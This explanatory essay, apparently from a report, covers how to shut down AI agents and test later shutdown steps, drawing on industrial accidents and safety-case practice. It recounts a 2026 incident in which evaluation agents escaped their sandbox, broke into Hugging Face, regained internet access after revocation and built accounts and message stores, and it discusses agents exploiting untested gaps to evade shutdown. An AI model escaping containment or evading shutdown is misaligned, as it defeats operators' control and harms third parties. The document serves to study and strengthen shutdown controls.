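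Fear of misuse can make a stop control too hard to use. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because officials worried about pranks. The authority ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

Requiring two people to approve an order reduces the risk of abuse but makes it more likely that nobody can give the order. Suppose each authorised person is unreachable in 10 per cent of emergencies, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of taking over each person's account in a year. If these events are independent, the rules compare as follows:

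| Who must approve the stop | Chance that nobody can order it in an emergency | Chance that an attacker can order it during the year |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two people | 1% | About 2% |
| Both of two people | 19% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three people | 2.8% | About 0.03% |

In this example, requiring approval from any two of three people is safer in both respects than relying on one person, though collecting two approvals takes longer. The advantage shrinks if all three are away on the same company trip or keep their passwords in the same place.

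Central authority also speeds up the decision to stop a system more than the work of stopping it. Perez notes that a single public authority would still need a working line of communication to each place where a system can be stopped, the right order of steps and confirmation that each stop had worked. If the power were split among several agencies, they would also have to coordinate. Similarly, the chief executive of the accounts-payable firm can order everyone to stop the agent at four o'clock, but the vendor's support desk will still be closed.

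### Actions agreed before the emergency

As a middle course, each organisation could keep its own controls but agree in advance to take certain actions on request. The payment provider might agree to hold for 24 hours any payments submitted with the agent's key if one of three named people sends a signed order. The vendor might agree to end every task carrying the agent's identifier while leaving procurement's tasks alone. Inside the firm, the identity team might let the operator block the agent's token renewals without asking first. None of these arrangements would let the operator send a payment or restart the agent.

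A hold is reversible, so the firm can let one person order it on fairly weak evidence. Cancelling the batch could require two people, who would have until the hold expired to examine the invoices. A wrongful hold still causes harm, such as late fees and angry suppliers, so the agreement should specify who covers the losses. Otherwise, the operator and provider may hesitate to request or place a hold.

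A person who notices a problem does not need the authority to order a shutdown. Perez describes a California rule, introduced after a refinery fire in 2012, that lets any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one. In the example, an invoice clerk who recognised a false supplier could alert the operator without first persuading a manager.

An agreement can also specify what happens if people can't decide. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. A firm that adopted this rule would have to accept some unnecessary interruptions, and would still need a person or an automatic control to carry out the pause.

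Perez proposes that each public emergency order identify the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users, give reasons and set conditions for restarting. Each order would expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it, and those affected could seek prompt review. Most of these limits would also suit a private agreement, but automatic expiry needs care. If the 24-hour hold expired, the provider would send the suspicious payments without anyone's approval. It would be safer for the provider to return any unreviewed payments to the firm, which could resubmit the genuine ones.

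All these agreements need time to work. Reid and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods before transactions between companies become final, and Perez proposes legally required delays for actions that could do enough harm to justify them. The batch due at eleven gives the firm seven hours to arrange a hold. If the agent could send instant payments, the money might be gone before the operator had signed the order. The firm could therefore let the agent schedule payments for a later date but not send them immediately.

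## What has happened when the first step worked and a later one failed?

Public records of AI agent shutdowns are scarce, so most evidence about failed later steps comes from industries with a longer history of accidents. In the three industrial accidents below, an initial action to stop the danger worked, at least for a time, but a later safeguard failed. In the fourth case, which involves AI agents, the operator revoked credentials two weeks before it began stopping the agents for good.

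### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan while three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station were running. All three shut down automatically. This stopped the nuclear chain reaction, but the fuel kept giving off heat, equal to about 6 or 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown and about 1 per cent a few hours later. In the larger reactors, 1 per cent was about 24 megawatts, enough to boil away the cooling water and eventually melt the fuel.

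Removing that heat required electricity. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power. Over the next few days, fuel melted in all three reactors.

Nuclear plants routinely test both their automatic shutdown systems and their emergency generators, and at Fukushima both worked when the earthquake struck. But routine tests run the generators in a dry building, so they don't check whether the generators would work in a flood. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the site, but it had not strengthened the defences by 2011.

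Reactor 1 also had a condenser that could cool it without pumps. Operators had been switching the condenser on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, and it was off when the flood cut the control power. The condenser's protective circuit was also fail-closed, so when it lost power it signalled the valves to shut, as it would if a pipe had broken. Fail-closed design makes sense for a control that blocks an agent's activity, but it can be dangerous in equipment that has to keep working after the halt.

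The site's manager, Masao Yoshida, directed the emergency cooling, but others also claimed a say in it. On 12 March, a TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office phoned and told him to stop pumping seawater into Reactor 1 because the government had not yet approved it. Yoshida quietly told his staff to ignore the order, then announced it to the room, and the pumping continued.

The accounts-payable firm would have a similar weakness if the operator and the identity team logged in to their controls through the same service. Tests of the halt and of revocation would both pass while that service was working. If it failed just after the operator pressed stop, the agent would be halted but the identity team couldn't revoke its token.

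### Piper Alpha, 1988

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform run by Occidental. Pipelines connected it to Occidental's Claymore platform, Texaco's Tartan platform and MCP-01, a gas compression platform run by Total. On the night of 6 July 1988, a gas leak on Piper Alpha exploded. A control room operator triggered the emergency shutdown, which stopped the platform's own production. The disaster killed 167 men, according to the government's statement in Hansard (1990), the record of the UK Parliament.

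After Piper Alpha stopped production, Claymore and Tartan continued to pump oil into a shared pipeline system, and the pressure could push oil back towards the fire. Gas was a separate problem because Tartan's gas crossed Piper Alpha on its way to MCP-01 without depending on any of Piper's processing equipment (Sylvester-Evans, 1990, *Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management*).

Each pipeline had an emergency shutdown valve on Piper Alpha, but closing a valve doesn't empty the pipe beyond it. Sylvester-Evans notes that the Claymore line held gas at about 1,000 pounds per square inch, nearly 70 times atmospheric pressure. The fire then heated the pipes themselves. The Loss Prevention Bulletin, a chemical engineering journal, gives the sequence:

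- At about 22.20, the gas line from Tartan ruptured, initially releasing about three tonnes of gas per second.
- At about 22.50, the line operated by Total ruptured. The explosion destroyed a rescue boat, killing two of its three crew and the six men they had just pulled from the sea.
- At about 23.20, the line to Claymore ruptured.

Seabed valves away from the platform could have limited how much gas reached the fire. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recalls in The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha* that management had rejected them and relied on the emergency shutdown valves.

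The managers of the connected platforms had little information when deciding whether to stop production. The anonymous blog moonmetrix reports that the first explosions cut communications between the platforms and that this delayed the shutdown on Claymore and Tartan. Retellings differ on whether Claymore's manager needed permission from shore to stop production or already had the authority and hesitated to use it. In either case, a standing instruction could have helped, such as one to stop production after seeing a fire on a connected platform or losing contact with it.

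The anonymous blogger thinks that stopping the oil sooner would probably have helped, but that stopping the gas sooner almost certainly would not have. An anonymous blog is weak evidence, but the pressure in the Claymore line makes the claim about gas plausible, because the gas already in the pipes was enough to feed a huge fire. The payment batch due at eleven poses the same problem, because the provider already has it.

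Some of Piper Alpha's safeguards had known faults. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reports Cullen's finding that even if the water spray system had started, scale would have blocked many of its heads. The problem was long-standing, but the company had not yet replaced the pipework. The diesel fire pumps were also on manual during diving operations, despite a recommendation to change the practice. More testing would have made little difference to these known faults unless someone had acted on the results.

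The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that the inquiry had also found that workers and management on the platform were not adequately trained or prepared for a major emergency.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. A blowout preventer, a large stack of valves and rams on the seabed, should have sealed the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) examines why it did not.

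The crew first closed a rubber ring around the drill pipe, but the ring leaked. At about 9.47 p.m., they closed a pipe ram, which sealed the well. But oil and gas already above the ram kept rising to the rig, and the first explosions came two minutes later.

The explosions probably cut the rig's power, communications and hydraulic supply to the preventer. Losing all three should trigger an automatic system called the deadman, which closes the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the drill pipe and seal the well. The preventer had two control units, the blue and yellow pods, each with two computers, and any one of the four should have been able to complete the sequence.

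| Function of the blowout preventer | Testing before the accident | Role or condition on 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the rubber ring around the pipe | Weekly | Closed but leaked |
| Closing the pipe rams | Weekly | Sealed the well for a few minutes |
| Closing the blind shear ram at low pressure | Weekly | Not part of the emergency sequence |
| Closing the blind shear ram at high pressure | No test required | Faulty valve in one pod; probably closed the blades partway |
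| Automatic deadman | No test required | One pod dead; the other probably worked by luck |

The low-pressure and high-pressure functions moved the same blades but used different valves. Low pressure can close the blades when no pipe is in the way, but cutting a pipe takes high pressure. The crew could therefore have watched the blades close every week without ever using the valve they would need in an emergency.

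Both pods had wiring faults. In the blue pod, a fault had drained a battery before the accident, leaving the pod unable to act. In the yellow pod, the high-pressure valve had two coils, either of which could open it, but the faulty wiring made them work against each other. If both had received power, the valve would have stayed shut. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concludes that the valve probably opened because another battery was too weak, so only one coil received power.

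After the accident, investigators ran the yellow pod's emergency sequence three times. It succeeded each time, but with a delay on the first run, when the weak battery had apparently not yet failed. The later runs succeeded only because two faults cancelled each other out, and replacing the battery, an obvious piece of maintenance, could have stopped the valve from opening.

Even then, the blades did not seal the well. The drill pipe had buckled and lay off-centre, so the blades punctured and only partly cut it, which let oil and gas flow again a few minutes after the crew had stopped them. The Board thinks the pressure difference that built up when the pipe ram sealed the well most likely buckled the pipe. If so, the successful halt caused the later step to fail.

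The Board considers this account the most likely but can't rule out some of the others. The blades may instead have closed on 22 April, when an underwater vehicle triggered a different emergency function. The evidence that the emergency equipment wasn't adequately tested doesn't depend on which account is right.

The deadman needed nobody's permission to act, so separate authority doesn't explain its failure. Transocean, which owned the rig, and BP, which was drilling the well, were mainly responsible for keeping it working. Transocean's staff had probably rebuilt the faulty valve on the rig. The company's instructions for that job included a test that would have exposed the wiring fault, but the Board found no record that anyone had done it. A 2003 study for the US offshore regulator contained this warning about deadman systems: "the only (and first) indication of unavailability is failure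 to operate when needed".

A firm could make the same mistake with an agent's credentials. Its identity team might revoke the credentials of retired software every week, but that would not be evidence that a separate emergency control for blocking the agent's credential renewals works.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their restricted environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes its response in a technical report, which gives these dates:

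| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline and revokes agent credentials |
| 6 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt version of the service online |
| 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 | Agents regain access to the public internet |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses that it has had a security incident |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation runs |
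| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about exposed credentials and learns that it has already replaced two of them |
| 23 | OpenAI's staff have reported all work involving the model family shut down |
| 29 | OpenAI shuts down another version of the model that it had since found |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the revocation to 4 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. According to the later technical report, the service failed late on 4 July and the revocation followed on 5 July.

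OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to one of the evaluations, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, the company found a much more serious compromise. It revoked the credentials, rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' communication with one another mattered, and the evaluations resumed two days later.

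On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but about 35 hours later agents reached the internet through it. Even if the three attempts were a random sample of what the agents would try, the earlier formula for repeated passes would allow a failure rate of up to 63 per cent. They were probably less informative than a random sample, since agents could learn from a blocked attempt and try something else.

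OpenAI attributes the renewed access to a separate weakness that nobody there had known about, so it doesn't mean that the revocation failed. The old credentials may have been useless by then, but agents that were still running could look for new ways out. This is a strong reason to halt an agent early if it is seeking access, and to keep it halted until someone has checked the other routes.

OpenAI's report gives no results from any earlier test of how quickly staff could stop these runs. On 19 July, the stop began about five and a half hours after the first alert. Investigation took up some of that time, as it did in the company's delayed stop in September.

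Stopping the runs left much to clean up. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six workloads that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The extra version of the model found on 29 July shows how hard it is to compile a complete list, even within one company.

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, had authority over Hugging Face credentials. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted the company only as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked the company to replace them. OpenAI's report confirms that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It doesn't confirm this for the rest, although Willison's summary could give the impression that all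 of them had already been replaced.

In this case, the separate authority acted before the operator knew to ask. Hugging Face could act because it had detected the intrusion itself and controlled the credentials. The two companies then compared records and found the same OpenAI server name and outside storage account in both investigations. The payment provider in the invoice example might likewise notice strange payments before the firm does, so the firm should give the provider a contact who can connect its warning to the agent.

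OpenAI's engineers were technically able to stop the evaluation on 27 June, but the staff on call didn't think the evidence justified it. The company now plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify other organisations and approve a restart.

### How far four cases can take the argument

These cases show that a later step can fail after a successful halt, and that access can return after a successful revocation. The causes include a flood that disables the power supply, another company's pipeline that keeps feeding the fire, an emergency valve that the weekly test never uses, and agents that find a new way out.

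These accidents can't establish how often a later step fails after the first one works. Anyone who looks for such accidents will find some, whether the true rate is high or low. Four failures in 40 emergencies would be a rate of 10 per cent, and four in 40,000 would be 0.01 per cent. Reactors around the world shut down automatically many times a year and then cool normally, but these events rarely attract a public inquiry.

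The comparison between physical plants and software also has limits. A stopped reactor needs active cooling, so a power outage alone can make the later shutdown steps fail. Many of the later steps in shutting down an agent consist of refusing something, such as a token or a connection, which a fail-closed service does by default.

The danger that remains after shutdown also changes differently over time in a reactor than in an agent system. A reactor's heat falls along a curve that engineers can calculate. A payment that an agent scheduled for eleven o'clock has no effect until eleven and then takes full effect, and a forgotten static key doesn't become safer with time.

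Another difference is that a token or a model can exist in several places without anyone having recorded the copies, while Piper Alpha's pipelines were large, fixed objects that appeared on engineering drawings. Oil and gas also don't look for another route when a valve closes. Failure rates for physical equipment are usually based on the assumption that the hazard won't adapt to the safeguards. The events of 8 July are a reason not to assume this about capable agents.

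Realistic tests, however, are often much cheaper for software. Cutting a drill pipe can damage the blades, and the Board acknowledges that repeated high-pressure closures might wear out the ram. Nobody can flood a nuclear plant to test whether its generators survive. But an identity team can create a spare token, revoke it and present it to the ledger a hundred times in an afternoon without damaging anything. Cost and danger are therefore a weaker excuse for not testing an agent's revocation than they would be for an oil rig.

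## How does safety engineering account for steps it cannot fully test?

An emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant may stay open for years. Closing it is the surest way to check that it works, but that stops production. Engineers in such industries have relied for decades on safety equipment they can only partly test, so they have developed ways to estimate the remaining risk and track what hasn't been tested.

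### Testing a valve without closing it

A shutdown valve cuts off the flow of fuel or chemicals in an emergency. It is part of a safety instrumented system, along with the sensors that detect the danger and the controller that signals the valve to close. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers those in process plants. As Nigri, Delle Site and colleagues explain in *Partial Stroke Tests*, the standards call a failure "dangerous undetected" if it stays hidden until a test or a real emergency reveals it. A valve stuck open can fail this way because it looks the same as a working valve that is open.

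Proof tests are meant to reveal these hidden failures. For a valve, this usually means a full stroke, or closing it completely, which normally requires taking the plant offline. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a university lecture slide deck, that shutting down and restarting a plant also carries risks. Some safety devices are even harder to test. *Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009), a French paper, notes that a full test would destroy a device designed to rupture, and that a fully realistic test of a toxic gas detector could cause more danger than it prevents.

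In a partial-stroke test, a shutdown valve closes part of the way, perhaps 15 or 20 per cent, and then reopens. A valve that has stuck open will fail this test, but passing doesn't show that the valve can close fully or seal tightly.

Engineers estimate the combined effect of partial and full tests with this approximation:

PFDavg ≈ C·λ·T1/2 + (1 − C)·λ·T2/2

- PFDavg is the average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the valve fails if an emergency comes at a random time.
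- λ is the number of dangerous undetected failures per hour.
- C is the test coverage, the share of those failures that a partial test would reveal.
- T1 is the number of hours between partial tests.
- T2 is the number of hours between full tests.

The formula halves the intervals because a failure at a random time between two tests stays hidden, on average, for half the interval. It assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate, that a full test finds all of them and that repairs take no time. It works well when the average time between failures is much longer than the test intervals.

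For example, a valve might have 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures per hour. The plant runs a partial test that reveals 70 per cent of them every 4,380 hours (six months).

| Type of failure | Full test every 35,040 hours (4 years) | No full test for 175,200 hours (20 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed by the partial test | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| Revealed only by a full test | 0.0105 | 0.0526 |
| Average probability of failure on demand | about 0.0136 | about 0.056 |

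With a full test every four years, the valve would fail in about one emergency in 74. With no full test for 20 years, it would fail in about one in 18, and the untested part would account for 94 per cent of that risk. Running the partial test every month instead of every six months would lower the 20-year probability of failure only from 0.056 to 0.053. That probability is an average over the 20 years, and the risk rises during that time. By the end, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the valve has a failure that the partial test can't reveal.

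Rausand and Lundteigen write that a plant can add partial tests either to become safer or to save money by doing full tests less often. A plant that does only a full test every four years has an average failure probability of 0.035. Adding partial tests and keeping the four-year schedule lowers this to 0.0136. If the plant adds the same partial tests but stretches the interval between full tests to about 12 years, the probability returns to 0.035, so the plant is no safer than before.

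### Where the coverage figure comes from

The result depends heavily on the coverage, C, and Rausand and Lundteigen warn that a perfect formula can't make up for an unrealistic value of C. They estimate C by listing the ways a valve can fail, how common each one is, and how likely a partial stroke is to reveal it. In their example, the share of failures of each type comes from equipment failure records combined with expert judgement.

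| How the valve fails | Share of dangerous undetected failures | Chance that a partial stroke reveals it | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not start moving | 32% | 100% | 32% |
| Starts but does not close completely | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Starts late | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Takes too long to close | 24% | 70% | 16.8% |
| Minor leak when closed | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Major leak when closed | 8% | 0% | 0% |

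The contributions add up to about 65 per cent. Rausand and Lundteigen then multiply this by a factor for how far engineers can trust the test's results, since a faulty position sensor could indicate that a stuck valve had moved. Their checklist gives a factor of 0.89, which reduces the coverage to about 58 per cent. Using that figure instead of 70 per cent raises the average failure probability in the four-year example from 0.0136 to 0.017.

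Coverage also depends on how the test moves the valve. Some plants run partial tests with the safety system's own controls, while others buy a separate device. If that device bypasses a component the valve needs in an emergency, the test could pass even though the component has failed. Deepwater Horizon's weekly tests had a similar gap because they never used the high-pressure valve.

Even a full-stroke test may miss some failures. *Why does my proof test coverage change with partial stroke testing*, from the engineering consultancy exida, gives an example with 1,980 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours, almost the same rate as above. A full-stroke test reveals 1,188 of them, or 60 per cent. Control Global's *SIS* describes a "reliability clock" that keeps running for the untested kinds of failure until someone replaces or rebuilds the device. If nobody does so for 20 years, the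 remaining 792 failures per billion hours alone give an average failure probability of about 0.07, however often the plant runs the full-stroke test.

Adding one test can also change the coverage of another. Suppose partial tests already catch 990 of exida's 1,980 failures. A full-stroke test would then find only 198 of the remaining 990, or 20 per cent, because the partial tests have already found most of the failures it can detect. Adding the original coverage figures, 50 per cent for the partial tests and 60 per cent for the full stroke, would give an impossible total of 110 per cent.

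### Tests that have to overlap

Nuclear plants have protection systems that shut down the reactor, start the emergency generators and turn on the cooling pumps. Engineers usually test these systems in sections, because a test of the whole chain could disrupt the plant. The tests cover the whole chain only if each one includes the connection to the next section. Otherwise, every section could pass even though a broken wire between two of them would prevent the system from working.

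The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addressed this problem in Generic Letter 96-01, *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits*, which it sent to every holder of a power reactor licence in January 1996. The letter describes a gap that the operator of the Fermi 2 plant in Michigan found when it reviewed its test procedures in 1994. One procedure covered the electrical side of a cooling pump's starting circuit and another covered the instruments and controls, but neither tested the conductors that connected the two.

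The review at Fermi 2 also found that several paths for starting an emergency generator had not been tested separately. If two switches can each start a generator and a tester operates both at once, the generator will start even if one switch is broken. The test shows that at least one path works, but in an emergency the plant might need the broken one.

The NRC asked plants to compare their circuit drawings with their test procedures and check that the tests covered every part, including parallel paths and the circuits that bypass or block a safety action. Plants then had to fill any gaps or justify an exception. The NRC estimated that each response would take an average of 2,000 hours of work. It also reminded plants to test the full function of any circuit they modified, because routine tests might not reveal a fault that the modification introduced.

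How much danger these gaps caused is debatable. The NRC acknowledged that the tests had probably missed only very small portions of the circuits, and it knew of no safety system that had failed in a real event because of a gap it had identified. In most cases, the circuits worked once someone tested them properly. But a fault in an untested portion could stay hidden for years, and the NRC had warned about the problem repeatedly since 1988 without solving it. The letter is good evidence that gaps are easy to miss even in a closely regulated industry, but not that they often cause accidents.

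Overlapping tests can still miss problems that appear only when the whole sequence runs. In 2019, Boeing's Starliner capsule failed to dock with the International Space Station on its first orbital test flight. *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, a NASA paper by Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, reports that Boeing had tested the software for the roughly 48 hours from launch to docking in chunks instead of one continuous run.

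### Recording how a test differs from the real thing

Spaceflight engineers use "test like you fly" to mean making tests as similar to the mission as possible. They can't reproduce every mission condition, since tests on the ground are subject to gravity. So they record each important difference between the test and the mission as an exception and work out what problems the test might miss because of it.

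White and Tilney (2016), in *Test Like You Fly Process Guide for Space, Launch, and Ground Systems*, give the example of WIRE, a NASA satellite launched in 1999 with a telescope cooled by frozen hydrogen. When the unit that controlled its explosive release devices switched on in orbit, a chip briefly sent false commands. The telescope's cover came off too early, the hydrogen escaped and the mission was over. Three differences between the tests and the flight had hidden the fault:

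- The chip misbehaved only after several hours without power. Engineers switched it on and off many times during component tests, but never left it off for long enough.
- In tests of the unit, the power supply raised the voltage slowly, so there was never enough to close the relays during the false commands. The satellite's own supply was faster.
- In tests of the whole system, the equipment standing in for the explosive devices had a delay of 23 milliseconds to protect its relays. The false commands ended within 14 milliseconds, so the equipment never recorded them.

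For every difference that could affect a mission's success, White and Tilney have engineers identify the flaws it might hide and the worst possible result of each. The engineers must also consider combinations of conditions, because some flaws appear only when two occur together. They then look for another test or an analysis that could rule each flaw out. If they find that a flaw exists, they repair it. If they can't determine whether it exists, someone with authority over the programme's risks has to decide whether to accept the risk.

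Gill and colleagues propose a similar process for NASA's Artemis Moon programme, in which some spacecraft are meant to connect for the first time in space. They grade the equipment in each test from A, for flight hardware connected to flight hardware, to D, for one commercial emulator connected to another. Each exception goes into a database along with its possible effects on the crew and the mission. They warn that approving an exception means only that the programme knows about the gap and accepts it, and does not reduce the risk. They also want engineers to start this work during test planning, since a programme that finds a gap just before launch may have time only to accept it.

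The Aerospace Corporation's *Design Assurance* advises treating a critical flaw that nobody has tested for as a risk to the whole programme, even when an analysis seems to rule it out. An analysis can include only the factors people know about at the time. For example, an analysis of WIRE's circuits would have missed the fault if it assumed that the chip would follow its specification from the moment it switched on.

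White and Tilney reject the usual practice of ranking critical flaws by how likely they seem. They argue that a flaw either exists or doesn't, and that engineers had considered many fatal flaws unlikely before launch. If a programme insists on a probability, they recommend 50 per cent. This doesn't work as an estimate, because two possible outcomes aren't necessarily equally likely. Under this rule, a spacecraft with ten independent suspected flaws would have a 99.9 per cent chance of containing at least one of them. But the rule is useful because it stops a team from dismissing a potentially fatal flaw because someone guessed it was unlikely.

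### Putting the evidence and the gaps in a safety case

OpenAI's Control Room requires a safety case for jobs involving agents. The method comes from older industries, where each case covers a particular use of a system in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and industries such as car-making and healthcare have since adopted it. Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date from the start of a system's development until the system goes out of service.

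The accounts-payable firm could write a small safety case about its ledger, using one-hour tokens and the control that blocks renewals:

| Part of the safety case | Content for the ledger |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can't read the ledger more than 70 minutes after a shutdown order |
| Argument | The identity team blocks renewals within 10 minutes, and any token issued before then expires within 60 |
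| Evidence | Test results for the block, and settings that show the token lifetime |
| Assumptions | The ledger checks expiry times, and someone on the identity team is available |
| Possible objection | The ledger might turn a token into a longer session |
| Untested | Whether the block works when the firm's login system is down |

Writing the case this way shows which facts the claim depends on. If the ledger does create longer sessions, the test of the renewal block is still valid, but the claim is false.

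Safety engineers call an objection of this kind a defeater. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reviews Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the ability to pursue hidden goals. For safety-critical systems, it recommends that any remaining defeater be a residual doubt whose risk the developer has assessed, communicated and accepted. Google DeepMind had listed important defeaters but had not analysed how critical each claim was or how much confidence it needed. The review also recommends that reviewers ask developers which parts of their case are weakest, ideally after forming their own view.

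A safety case can also be explicit that the evidence does not exist yet. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a trial case for deciding whether to fund more work on a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case therefore argues only that RobotCorp could show that the agent is safe to deploy once it had built the specified controls and the evidence had met its objectives.

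Feakins and colleagues argue that many of the safety cases proposed for advanced AI rely too much on tests of a finished model and too little on the decisions developers made while building it. One framework links evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. They also warn of "paper safety", in which people write a safety case to confirm a decision already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases harm how people reason, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that gathering evidence about risks throughout development is what a safety case is for. Listing the untested parts helps only if the list is read by someone with the authority to refuse to proceed.

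OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". The company says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

### Compensating for what nobody has tested

When engineers can't fully test a safety function, they can reduce the chance that it fails or the harm if it does. Many shutdown valves have a spring that closes them if they lose power or air pressure. With this fail-safe default, a failed power supply causes an unnecessary shutdown instead of creating a hidden danger. But the spring can't close a valve that has rusted in place.

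Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the job. Suppose the plant fits two identical valves on the same pipe, and either can stop the flow. Leaving out repair times, Rausand and Lundteigen's formula gives an average failure probability of about 0.00025 for the pair if the valves fail independently, compared with 0.0136 for one valve. If one failure in ten disables both valves, for instance because the same dirt gets into both, the pair's probability rises to about 0.0016, more than six times as high.

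WIRE had a weakness of this kind. Its release devices needed separate arm and fire commands to go off, but the same chip controlled both commands and falsely sent them at the same time.

Visual inspection can reveal corrosion or loose wiring without operating the equipment. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) counts it as a partial test because it reveals only some failures. Inspection therefore helps most when it targets the failures that other tests miss.

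Operating limits reduce the harm from failures, including unforeseen ones. A plant can run at lower pressure, store less fuel near the equipment or stop production when a full test is overdue. The accounts-payable firm could limit how much its agent can pay out in a day. This would reduce the firm's losses if revocation failed, though it wouldn't make revocation more reliable.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection for the company's models, so that if one fails, others may prevent harm, limit the consequences or alert staff. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. The layers help less if they can fail together, as the two valves can.

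### What carries over to AI agents

The accounts-payable firm can use the method behind the coverage table by listing the ways each later step could fail and marking which failures its tests would reveal. For revocation, the list might include a request that the identity service rejects, a notice that never reaches the ledger, and a restarted agent that gets a new token. A test that checks only the identity service's records would reveal the first failure but not the other two.

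Putting a percentage on that coverage is much harder. Rausand and Lundteigen could use industry records of how valves fail, but no comparable records exist for agent shutdowns. A test that reveals nine of ten listed failures has 90 per cent coverage only if all ten are equally likely and the list is complete. Until better data exists, a firm can learn more from a list of the failures its tests would miss than from a percentage.

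The principle of overlap between tests applies almost unchanged to AI agent systems. Suppose the identity team tests whether it can mark a token as revoked, and the ledger team tests whether the ledger rejects every token on its blocked list. Both tests could pass even if no revocation ever reached that list. This is the same problem as the untested conductors at Fermi 2, and it is more likely when different companies run the identity service and the ledger. One of the tests therefore has to follow a real revocation from the identity service to the ledger.

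A firm can also record exceptions to its halt test. In the accounts-payable example, the record might look like this:

| How the test differed from an emergency | What this could hide | Worst result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent was idle | A payment tool that keeps running after the halt | A payment goes out after the shutdown order | Operator repeats the test with the tool running |
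| Nobody tried the payment key afterwards | The provider still accepts the key | Someone with a copy submits payments | Unresolved; finance director lowers the daily payment limit |
| The test took place on a weekday morning | The vendor has nobody on duty at night | The sub-agent runs until morning | Head of risk accepts this for three months |

The table assigns each gap to a named person, and the last row includes a date for reconsidering the gap. But the head of risk can accept only the firm's own share of the risk. If the sub-agent could also damage another customer's data, the vendor and that customer have an interest in the decision too.

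### Where constant failure rates fit poorly

The valve formula assumes that a failure is equally likely in every hour. That is reasonable for random faults during equipment's working life, but less so for old equipment, which fails more often as it wears out. Software doesn't wear out, so revocation that works today will usually work tomorrow unless someone changes the software, the settings or the systems around it.

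Suppose the firm makes 20 changes a year to its identity system, and each has a 1 per cent chance of breaking revocation without anyone noticing. If the firm tests revocation every six months, each fault stays hidden for an average of three months, so revocation is broken about 5 per cent of the time. If it tests within an hour of every change, revocation is broken for at most 12 minutes a year on average. Both figures assume that the test always reveals the fault and the firm fixes it at once. The difference is a strong reason to test after changes, as the NRC advised for modified circuits. Gill and colleagues also want engineers to check whether earlier test results still hold after a software change. The firm still needs regular tests, because the vendor or the payment provider may change something without telling the firm.

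A permission may be missing from the start, so the valve formula does not fit it. That formula would give a new system a failure probability that starts close to zero and rises slowly. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that whoever set up the emergency account forgot to let it block renewals, the chance of failure is 5 per cent on the first day and stays there until someone tests or corrects the permission. Even a thousand tests of the halt would not show whether the account can block renewals. A single test that uses the permission would, and its result would hold until the next change.

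The formula fits worst when an agent trying to keep its access might search for failures the tests missed, because coverage depends on how often each failure occurs by chance. If a firm's tests cover 99 per cent of accidental failures but the agent can find and exploit the rest, the agent's chance of keeping access could be close to 100 per cent. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have historically kept safety cases separate from security cases. Shutting down an AI agent may require both, because the same missing control could allow an accident or help an agent evade shutdown.

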